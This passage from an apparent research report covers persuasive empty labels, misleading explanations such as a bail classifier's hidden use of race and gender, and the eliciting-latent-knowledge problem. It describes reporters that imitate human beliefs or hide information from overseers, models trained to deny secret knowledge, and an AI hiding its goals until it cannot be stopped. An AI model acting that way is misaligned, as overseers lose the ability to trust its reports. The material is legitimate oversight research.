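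Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, tested this with medical diagnoses. In one scenario, a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has unfounded worries about being infected by parasites. One replies, "Because he has perreptophobia." In one version, the colleagues had learned that mental health experts accept this name. In the other, they had found no record of such a condition and had made up the name. In both versions, nothing else was known about perreptophobia. Participants rated how well the reply answered the psychiatrist's question.

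In an experiment with 361 people, participants rated a reply containing a name for the symptoms as a better answer when experts already used that name. The reply was the same in both versions, so its length, fluency and number of claims can't explain the difference. A second experiment, with 360 people, included cases where the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. Participants still preferred established names, and these names made them more inclined to believe in a common cause, even though they had acknowledged that there was none.

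Mental health professionals were more skeptical than laypeople and generally considered uninformative names bad explanations, but they still preferred commonly used names to made-up ones. When the researchers pointed out the difference between established and made-up names, the professionals lost this preference but laypeople kept it.

A label can make an explanation more convincing even when the listener doesn't belong to the community that uses it. *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities* (Molnar and Sloman, 2025) reports four experiments in which American partisans judged circular explanations, which explain something merely by naming or restating it. Both Democrats and Republicans found these explanations more informative when either party commonly used the label than when no community did. They were also more easily persuaded by their own party's labels than by the other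 party's.

Goodman's rule does not justify these preferences, because it applies only when hypotheses conflict. "He has perreptophobia" adds no prediction to "he has these symptoms." People seem to trust a well-established word even when its history is irrelevant to the question.

### One cause or two

People also care how many causes an explanation has. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) describes early experiments in which participants read about Cheryl, who is tired, nauseous and gaining weight. They strongly preferred the explanation that she is pregnant to the explanation that she has a stomach virus, has stopped exercising and has mononucleosis. This preference may just have been sound reasoning about probability, since three separate problems at once are usually less likely than one.

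Later experiments therefore told participants how common each disease was. When one disease and a combination of two were equally likely to explain the symptoms, most people chose the single disease. Most chose the combination only once it was ten times as likely. Under a simplicity prior, a bias of that size would correspond to a description about 3.3 bits shorter. People who chose a single disease when it was unlikely also tended to remember it as more common than it had been.

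This preference for a single cause has limits. When researchers stated the probability of each explanation outright, people chose the more probable one. Adults also showed no preference for simplicity in a children's version of the task, which had easier numbers. Lombrozo concludes that people rely on simplicity when they have no clearer guide to what is probable.

People judge how simple an explanation is by counting the causes it leaves unexplained. Suppose a patient is tired and has lost weight. One explanation is that the patient has insomnia and a poor appetite, for unrelated reasons. Another is that depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation involves three causes rather than two, but leaves only the depression unexplained. In experiments with this structure, participants chose explanations with fewer unexplained causes more often than the probabilities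 justified. They showed no preference for fewer causes in total.

A new word can reduce the number of unexplained causes in an explanation. A doctor could define "Cheryl's syndrome" as a stomach virus, a lack of exercise and mononucleosis, and then name one unexplained cause instead of three. Participants in these experiments knew which causes were separate, so we can't tell from the results whether this trick would work. It might, since participants studied by Hemmatian and colleagues came to suspect a common cause for symptoms they knew had occurred together by chance.

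Lombrozo also describes cases where people prefer complexity. Adults rated longer explanations as better, and mock jurors were more influenced by an article when it used complex language. People sometimes think an argument with more premises supports its conclusion better. When fitting curves to data, they sometimes favour a more complex curve because it seems to fit more closely. These findings don't necessarily contradict the preference for fewer causes, because they measure other kinds of complexity, and an explanation with a single cause can still be long and difficult to read.

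### Jargon at equal length

Longer explanations often contain more technical terms, so researchers need to separate the effects of length and jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, did this as part of nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing the candy can result in visible light. In a second version of the same length, which used jargon, "charged leptons collide" and release electromagnetic waves.

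The researchers made the same replacement in complete explanations, which described each step from crushing the sugar to static electricity to light, and in minimal ones, which fell in between. The table shows by how many points the jargon changed the average ratings.

| Explanation | Participants | Change in satisfaction | Change in comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 737 | +0.40 | −0.48 |
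| Minimal | 734 | −0.31 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 733 | −0.39 | −0.83 |

Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, even though people found them harder to understand. It made the better explanations less satisfying. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the technical term fills it. Their argument is supported by the finding that people rated circular explanations as having fewer gaps when jargon was added. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people can't have been relying on prior knowledge of the terms.

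Even the equal-length version may add a claim as well as change the vocabulary. "Charged leptons collide" sounds like a description of what happens inside the candy, and readers may have given credit for that description rather than for the unfamiliar words.

The researchers also found two ways to reduce the effect. In one experiment, they asked 512 people to read circular explanations and then write their own. Before writing, people rated the explanations with jargon about 1.1 points more satisfying than those without it, but afterwards the gap was about 0.5 points. In another experiment with 1,026 people, a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer also made jargon less effective.

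### Race and gender left out

Readers can also come to trust an explanation because it describes a decision in terms they approve of. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with a classifier that predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if a court released them on bail. The classifier was a list of if-then rules that relied partly on race and gender. In a survey, 47 law students had said such a system should most clearly avoid these two features. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

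The researchers then wrote three other lists of rules to explain the classifier, each matching its predictions for at least 97% of defendants. Explanations that left out race and gender could match it this closely because other features in the data are correlated with race and gender. In the main test, 41 of the 47 students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

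Lakkaraju and Bastani report that only 9.1% of those who saw the classifier's own rules trusted it. Trust was 10% when an explanation mentioned race and gender alongside the two approved features, 70% when it left out all four features, and 88% when it left out race and gender but included the approved features. They report that this last group was 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier as the first.

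The exact ratio means little, because only about ten people saw each version. The 9.1% is one person out of eleven, and a second "yes" would have halved the ratio. The participants were students who answered one question about one classifier. But the gap between about one in ten and at least seven in ten is too large to dismiss as chance. The reasons the students gave also suggest their answers depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules.

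This deception needed no new or technical words. The choice of units hid part of what the classifier was doing, as it did with the regrouped features in Shapley explanations. Asking questions may help. Only one of the other six students trusted the classifier when they could explore it, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races.

### Explanations written by language models

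A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, right or wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects people who can follow an argument but cannot easily check it. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each one eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, together with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

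| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was less than four points. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily account for that increase, and even for the seven-point drop in accepted wrong answers when people saw both sides. The larger change was in right answers, which people accepted more often when they saw the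 full reasoning or a one-sided argument.

The study gives better evidence that an explanation can seem helpful without being informative. In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written the argument after the answer already existed. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36% of the time when they did not, but their judgments were correct less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%).

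*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) varied the style of the explanation while keeping its length and reading level roughly the same. The 320 participants predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. All saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an older language model, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

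In this task, neither the explanations nor their style significantly changed how often participants were right. Participants followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase this further. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that explanations can mislead people. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect answers when they saw sources or inconsistencies in the explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

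A source's reputation can persuade people as well as its text. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compares AI and human advisers who tried to persuade people of true or false answers. A record of helpful advice made the AI advisers more persuasive, but not the human ones. Arguing for the true answer helped the human advisers most clearly.

None of these experiments tests the effect of vocabulary alone. Palod and colleagues' explanations differed in length and content as well as wording, and Marusich and colleagues' most persuasive style included exaggerated claims. No study found for this report changes only the vocabulary of AI-written explanations while keeping length, fluency and the number of claims the same. The nearest evidence comes from explanations written by researchers. Hemmatian and colleagues changed only who used the words, and Cruz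 and Lombrozo changed the words without changing the length. Similar effects probably occur with AI-written text, but their size is unknown.

### Hearing the other side

One proposed safeguard is to have a second AI argue against the first. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tests this with factual claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited some judges who shared the scientific consensus and others who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed claims before and after hearing either a debate between two AIs or a single AI adviser.

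Debate raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups of judges improved by about 7 percentage points. The single adviser lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%. These judges' initial beliefs matched the scientific consensus, and hearing a one-sided argument seems to have led some of them to abandon correct answers.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares a single adviser with two forms of debate and with group discussion. In one form of discussion, a person talked with two language models that each argued for a different statement. The difference described in the paper's title matters if developers want to use weaker models as judges in place of people.

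Debate could help especially against empty labels, because an opponent can ask what a label adds, much as Cruz and Lombrozo's follow-up question exposed the gap in a circular explanation. The COVID-19 experiment did not test whether debate helps in this way. But if both debaters used the same familiar but misleading term, neither would have a reason to challenge it.

### When a name is worth something

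Trusting a familiar name is often sensible. Most medical names refer to conditions that doctors have studied, and a patient who learns the name can look up treatments and find other people with the same condition. Lombrozo points out that jargon is often a sign of expertise and that longer explanations usually contain more information. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that commonly used names are informative so often that people come to rely on them by habit, even when a name adds no information.

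Cruz and Lombrozo also say their participants were not necessarily irrational. Someone who cannot judge an explanation of molecular biology can still treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something experts understand. In some of their experiments, jargon made people more willing to defer to experts, which is usually wise for someone without training.

This defence works only if the people who use a term generally know what it stands for. Cruz and Lombrozo worry that language models may learn to use jargon because people find it satisfying, although their experiments did not test this. A technical term would then be a less reliable sign of knowledge, because a model could use it as easily in a wrong explanation as in a right one.

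A name can also be useful before anyone knows what it refers to. Giffin and colleagues note that the medieval scholars whom Molière mocked thought a "virtue" was a real power inside opium. The scholars could not say what this power was, but they were right that something in opium makes people sleep. In the early nineteenth century, a chemist isolated the substance, which we now call morphine.

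## When the overseer's concepts differ from the model's

An overseer, the person or system that judges an AI's outputs or explanations, may have to ask the AI what its concepts mean. The AI has to answer using the overseer's concepts, even if its own are very different. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied this problem through a story about a diamond in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for ARC.

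### The diamond in the vault

The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search program tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

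The predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly unless its internal state somehow reflected the theft. In this sense, the AI knows about the theft. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge, but rely on clear cases in which the model's accurate prediction depends on the theft but its answer is that no theft took place.

The obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly about scenes they cannot judge. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training:

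- The direct translator converts the predictor's concepts into ours. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think of a diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching description.
- The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

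| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it past the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers for every scene that people can label, so they get the same score in training. Similarly, the green and grue laws make the same predictions until 2030. The reporters' answers differ when people cannot see what happened. If people sometimes mislabel a scene, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

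Better labels help only up to a point. One way to get them is to have someone operate the vault, try to fool a second person who watches the video, and then label the scene truthfully. If the operator exploits one of a hundred known flaws in the camera's software, the operator knows which one, while the observer may not think of it. But a reporter could learn to simulate a more careful person who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack based on an undiscovered fact about transistors, and no operator could supply training examples of such an attack.

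*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates the difficulty in causal terms. In its example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the developers' measurements, but they never observe it directly, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

### Charging for length

If the training answers cannot separate the two reporters, perhaps a penalty on length can. A translator only has to define our concepts in the predictor's terms, so its length is roughly the length of those definitions. A simulator has to include those concepts too, along with everything a person believes about how they are connected. So it seems the translator should be shorter.

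Christiano and colleagues point out that it depends on the predictor whether translating its concepts into ours is simpler than simulating a human. As an illustration, with figures nobody has measured, suppose simulating a human takes a million bits. Translation might take ten thousand bits if the predictor's concepts resemble ours, and a hundred million if they don't.

| Illustrative case | Direct translator | Human simulator | The penalty favours |
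|---|---|---|---|
| AI's concepts resemble ours | 10,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Translator, by 990,000 bits |
| AI's concepts are very different | 100,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Simulator, by 99,000,000 bits |

Making the penalty stronger or weaker does not change the result, because both reporters fit the training answers equally well and any penalty favours the shorter one. The simulator's length depends only on how complicated people are, whereas the translator's can grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as physical fields. To count the people in a room, a translator would have to convert fields into atoms, atoms into molecules, molecules into solid objects, and those objects into people. Training a separate reporter for each question shortens the translator, but even one question can require a long translation.

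They accept that this example is unrealistic, and that the physical world is too simple for translations to keep getting longer without limit. How often the second row of the table applies depends on how much the concepts of AI systems and people come to overlap.

Human error can also reverse the result in the first row. Suppose people mislabel 1% of scenes, always in ways the simulator reproduces. A two-part code must then list the exceptions to the translator's answers, which takes about 0.08 bits per scene. After about 12 million scenes, the exceptions take up 990,000 bits, and with more scenes the simulator gives the shorter message even though the AI's concepts resemble ours.

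The million-bit figure also assumes that the reporter must describe a human from scratch. A predictor that often forecasts what people will do may already contain a model of human beliefs. If a 5,000-bit program could find and use that model, the simulator would be shorter than the translator in both rows, because, as with the rigged machine V, a program's length depends on what is already built in.

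Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning from the video. The penalty could fail if the predictor has, say, ten trillion variables and looking up the relevant ones takes longer than simulating a person. But they could not rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

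They want a method that still works when AI systems become far more capable than people, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. Their counterexamples therefore show that a length penalty can fail, but not how often it would. Paul Christiano put the chance of finding a method that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Answers drawn from a random seed

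The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal and how each can fail.

Some proposals compare two situations that have the same predicted video, but a real diamond in one and a fake in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, while a translator gives different ones. We could therefore reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

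The counterexample is a reporter that treats the internal state as a random seed, an arbitrary number used to make a random choice. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 5% chance that the diamond was fake. For each internal state, the reporter uses the seed to choose one of the situations that person would consider possible, so it reports a fake 5% of the time. Among 1,000 situations with identical videos, 50 of which contain a fake, it would report about 50 fakes but be right about only two or three. Its answers vary as the reward requires, and a person would find them plausible, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is real.

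One possible fix is to reward the reporter's answers only if a second AI can use them, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help much with this. But the reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

Another proposal is to penalize answers that change suddenly between nearly identical situations. In a series of thefts, for example, the thief might put up the screen in 1 second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The real events change only slightly from one theft to the next, but the simulator's answer suddenly flips from "stolen" to "safe". We could penalize this jump only if we could tell when two situations are nearly the same, and the predictor's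 internal state may be a poor guide. If it stores a list of sentences, inserting "not" greatly changes what the list describes while barely changing the list itself. Gärdenfors's test for natural properties had the same weakness, since how close two things are depends on how we describe them.

### Cheap model-theoretic truth

Even a guarantee that the reporter only translates might not solve the problem. The reason comes from model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences become true under different interpretations. An interpretation assigns each name to an object and each predicate to a set of objects. Training a reporter amounts to searching for an interpretation that assigns English words to parts of the predictor. The only feedback is whether the teacher's answers come out true, and a great many interpretations can make them true.

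For example, suppose a small predictor's internal state consists of 20 numbers, each 0 or 1, so it has 1,048,576 possible states. If a teacher labels 1,000 of them "diamond present" or "diamond absent", there are 2^1,047,576 ways to label the rest. Any state the teacher has not labelled is "diamond present" in exactly half of these.

Hilary Putnam used a similar argument in the late 1970s to question whether anything fixes what our words refer to. Suppose a diamond is on a pedestal and an egg is in a drawer. We could reinterpret "diamond" to refer to the egg, and "on the pedestal" to apply to the egg exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal, and to the diamond exactly when the egg is. "The diamond is on the pedestal" would then be true in exactly the same situations as before. Putnam showed that we can reinterpret a whole language this way without changing the truth of any sentence.

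That swap would not harm the vault's owner, who would still get the right answer in every situation. Putnam's other argument is more worrying here. A theorem of logic guarantees that any consistent theory is true under some interpretation, and if the world contains enough things, the interpretation can be about those things. Even a theory that is badly wrong about diamonds would then be true, because "diamond" would refer to whatever makes the theory true.

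A reporter could similarly work out what the teacher would say, then construct an interpretation of the predictor that makes this answer true. It would formally be a translator, but it would give the same answers as the human simulator. This would exploit the same freedom that lets unrestricted alignment maps match any algorithm to a network. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of ARC's contest, warns that a search for any mapping between the AI's model and ours may find the human simulator.

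Lewis replied to Putnam that words refer to natural properties where possible, so a strange interpretation is wrong even if it makes every sentence true. Others hold that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds caused people to use the word. Putnam answered that this causal requirement is just more theory, because we can reinterpret the word "cause" as freely as "diamond".

Lewis rejected this answer because the interpretation must actually respect natural properties, not merely make the sentence "it respects natural properties" come out true. His reply works especially well for reporters, because developers can build a constraint into the training procedure, which selects among reporters, instead of adding another sentence for the reporter to interpret.

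One of the prize-winning proposals imposes a causal constraint. It makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "stolen", lets the predictor finish its calculation, and checks the reporter's other answers. If "stolen" refers to the right thing, those answers should describe a world in which somebody stole the diamond. Developers still have to decide how to measure the size of a change.

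Researchers could also use the history of a concept. We know what "Neptune" refers to partly because astronomers gave that name to a particular planet in 1846 and passed it on. Similarly, researchers could watch for when a predictor first forms a concept in training, label the concept while the network is still simple, and follow it as the network grows. They could also train the reporter to imitate experts who interpret small parts of the network. Both methods provide evidence about the network itself as well as about the teacher's answers, but a reporter trained to imitate experts would copy any mistakes they consistently made.

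### Correct values from mistaken ratings

A developer who knew what the overseer believed might not need those beliefs to be correct. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when knowing a person's beliefs is enough to recover what that person values. They start from an early experiment in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The people who rated videos of the AI sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it. If we know what the raters believed, we can interpret a high rating as approval of grasping the ball, not of holding the hand in front of it.

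In their model, people describe behaviour by a set of features and attach a value to each. Two formulas use the same values:

- True worth of a behaviour = sum over features of (how far the feature is really present) × (its value)
- A person's rating = sum over features of (how far the person believes the feature is present) × (its value)

Suppose the features are "diamond safe" and "alarm ringing". A person rates one video 10 because they believe the diamond is safe and the alarm is silent, and rates another 7 because they believe the diamond is safe but the alarm is ringing. A safe diamond is therefore worth 10 and a ringing alarm −3. If the diamond in the first video was actually a fake, the behaviour that produced the video was worth 0, and developers can train the AI on that figure.

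Now suppose that in every video the person believes the diamond is safe and the alarm is ringing, and rates it 7. From the ratings we can learn only the sum of the two values. The safe diamond could be worth 10 and the alarm −3, or 3 and 4, so a behaviour that keeps the diamond safe in silence might be worth 10 or 3. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. To find it, we take every change to the feature values that leaves all the ratings the same, and work out how it changes the true worth of each behaviour.

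They prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person believes they have seen. In the first example, "alarm only" is the second video's features minus the first's, so it must be worth 7 − 10, or −3. Knowing something about the person's values in advance can also remove the ambiguity. If we know the person does not care about the alarm, a rating of 7 means the diamond is worth 7.

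The theorem assumes that developers know the person's features, how far each is actually present in every behaviour, and what the person believes. But ARC wanted the reporter in order to find out whether the diamond is really there. Lang and Forré therefore relax the assumption and let developers use a different set of features, as long as some linear translation turns those features into the person's and agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation. They suggest taking the features from a large pretrained model, much as sparse autoencoders do.

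A larger set of features is more likely to include everything the person cares about, but determining all the values generally takes more varied ratings. The set can also be too small to be useful. Lang and Forré describe a model with a single feature, "goodness", which fits any person perfectly. To use it, developers would have to know how much goodness each behaviour contains, which is what they set out to learn. Like Lewis's predicate F, this feature makes the description short by putting the whole answer into one undefined term.

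### Extending a concept to new cases

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the search for the right translation between an AI's concepts and ours. In response to its report, some alignment researchers asked what would follow if a method could do this automatically and safely. They start with an "easy set" of cases that people can answer perfectly. They require the method never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and to answer "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

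Under these modest requirements, any new "yes" must be correct, so we can add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If the method always works, and we can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process stops only when it has correctly determined, for every case, whether the diamond is in the vault, even though it started from a limited set of labels.

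The researchers doubt that a method given only labels for factual questions can extend a concept correctly to strange cases, because doing so depends on what we value. Suppose a surgeon could turn a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs would look healthy, but it would starve because its body could not use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm its owner cared about. To treat the two cases differently, a method would need information about what people want from dogs and diamonds, which those labels do not include. The researchers hoped to turn this puzzle into a proof that no such method exists, but did not find one.

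Critics reply that a reporter can answer "unclear". A planner could then choose plans under which the diamond is clearly safe, and nobody would need to decide whether a diamond ground to dust is still a diamond. They also object that the argument assumes its conclusion, because including cases where the question's meaning is in doubt already makes it implausible that the method would always work.

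This is a good defence of ARC's project, which covers only questions with clear answers. But people cannot always tell which questions those are. Someone who had never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed would think that whether the mirrored dog was healthy had a clear answer.

The safety guarantee also has to be nearly perfect for the process to run for many rounds. If each round had a 1% chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be 37%.

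### Tests on current models

Researchers can test elicitation only where they know the right answer, so the tests from 2025 and 2026 use concepts that people already have. These tests provide evidence about whether a method finds the right concept among familiar ones, but little evidence about whether it would work on an AI whose concepts are very different.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model replied as if the user were a woman, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. An auditor model used various techniques to try to guess the secret. In every setting, the techniques that worked best used only the text the trained model produced, not its internal state.

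Other methods look for truth inside a network. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained with a limited number of labels generalized reasonably well, and suggests they may be a promising way to elicit knowledge. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models that play people from past eras. The directions of its probes for truth and for what an era believed were almost unrelated. This is encouraging because a direct translator needs a predictor that distinguishes what is true from what people think, but the paper cautions that its truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

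Finding the right direction is harder without reliable labels. One method looks for a direction along which a statement and its denial get confident, opposite scores. Truth meets this condition, but so does any other property that a statement has and its denial lacks. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests this method and others, including probes trained on the easy task of comparing numbers and then used on harder tasks.

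In one test, the models had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when one of the solutions had extra punctuation, and by less than 2 points when its tense was changed. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. All but one type of method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

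Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods tend to find whatever property is most prominent in the model. They tested small open models and did not try methods that retrain the whole model, so other methods might do better. But agreement with a character is close to what a human simulator would report, and it was the most disruptive of the three additions. The correct labels revealed the problem, and nobody would have those labels in real use.

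*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and telling the model how good each evaluator is. Developers would then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. If the model learned how answers change as evaluators improve, it might give better answers than the best evaluator in its training could recognize. But many patterns fit the same range of evaluators and imply different answers for the ideal one.

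A different approach is to have a language model read another model's internal state and describe it in English. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that these descriptions may come from the describing model's own knowledge rather than from the internal state. On six kinds of factual question, one such method was right 64% of the time with Llama 3, and so was Llama 3 when it saw only the original text.

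They then taught a model about invented people with invented favourite foods, drinks and games. Two methods for reading its internal state answered none of the questions about these people correctly. In the reverse test, the model doing the reading had learned the invented facts and the model being read had not. A faithful reader should have scored zero, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 50%, depending on the method and the question. Guessing could explain some of the correct answers, since each question had at most ten possible answers. Because the facts were invented, the reader could only have got the rest from its own training, recognizing the subject and supplying what it had already learned, as a human simulator would.

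Natural language autoencoders are meant to keep people from reading their own interpretations into a model's internal states. One model describes an internal state in English, another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts them with sparse autoencoders, whose features people have to label afterwards.

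A description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared true descriptions with alternatives, using a model to score how well each fitted the internal state. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other states. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims had been made false (chance is 50%).

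*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests descriptions with questions that have known answers, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. This checks a description against a fact about the world instead of against the internal state it is supposed to help reconstruct. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the paper also prompts the model for the answer directly, in 32 wordings.

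*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also argues that a good reconstruction does not show that every claim in a description is true of the internal state. It proposes training the model so that others can decode its internal states more reliably. Developers would then shape the model's concepts partly to help its overseers, instead of trying to translate whatever concepts training had produced.

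## Whether people and machines can come to share concepts

An overseer would have much less to translate if an AI's concepts were like ours. AI systems might arrive at human concepts by themselves as they improve, or people and machines might teach each other the concepts they lack.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world is structured so that very different learners will tend to form the same high-level concepts. For instance, anyone predicting how hard a gas will push on a piston does better to track its temperature and pressure than every molecule. If the hypothesis is right, most human concepts have fairly short translations into the concepts of a powerful AI.

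According to the related Platonic representation hypothesis, large neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if they learn from different kinds of data. A network turns each item it processes into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Researchers can then check whether items that lie close together in one network also lie close together in another.

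Chess offers some evidence that machines and people can arrive at the same concepts. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could be accurately predicted from the program's internal state. Since AlphaZero did not copy these concepts from people, they probably arise from the game itself. But chess gives every player the same board, rules and goal, which makes agreement more likely than it would be elsewhere.

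Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, found signs that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. They fed its network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions the internal states covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the layer that proposes moves, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The evidence is weak because the differences are only about 5% and 3%, and a direction is not necessarily a concept.

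Similar representations also don't guarantee shared concepts. Two people could agree completely about which paint samples look alike, while one has separate words for blue and green and the other has a single word for both. Measuring how similar the samples look to each person would not reveal this difference, because a concept also depends on where a person draws its boundaries. And two networks can resemble each other without either resembling a person.

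Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that larger models won't automatically close the gap between human and machine concepts. They expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people, since we don't yet know how to do what those machines will do. This doesn't quite follow because, as Schut and colleagues point out, a machine can also outperform people through sheer computing power, and it could do so with concepts we already have.

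### If concepts diverge

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects powerful AI systems to think in concepts alien to ours. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, works out what would follow. Wentworth assumes that people will build superhuman systems that pursue goals, and starts with an extreme case in which a faithful translation of human concepts is too long to fit inside the AI. Several things then go wrong:

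- Developers cannot give the AI human values or make it follow instructions as people mean them, because nothing inside it corresponds to that meaning.
- An AI that wants to keep "humans" around applies its own concept of a human, and may replace us with something cheaper that fits.
- Interpretability research finds only rough correlations, which fail in new situations.
- The AI knows that its goals differ from ours, so it has a reason to hide them until people can no longer stop it.

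In such a world, Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable, but he gives only about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right about concepts. In a less extreme version, the translation exists but is long, and developers would need great precision to get it into the AI.

In his reply to the post, Yudkowsky says an AI may well have a concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. It is less likely to share our concept of "easy to understand", which depends on what human minds find difficult. He puts human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) in the same group as "easy to understand".

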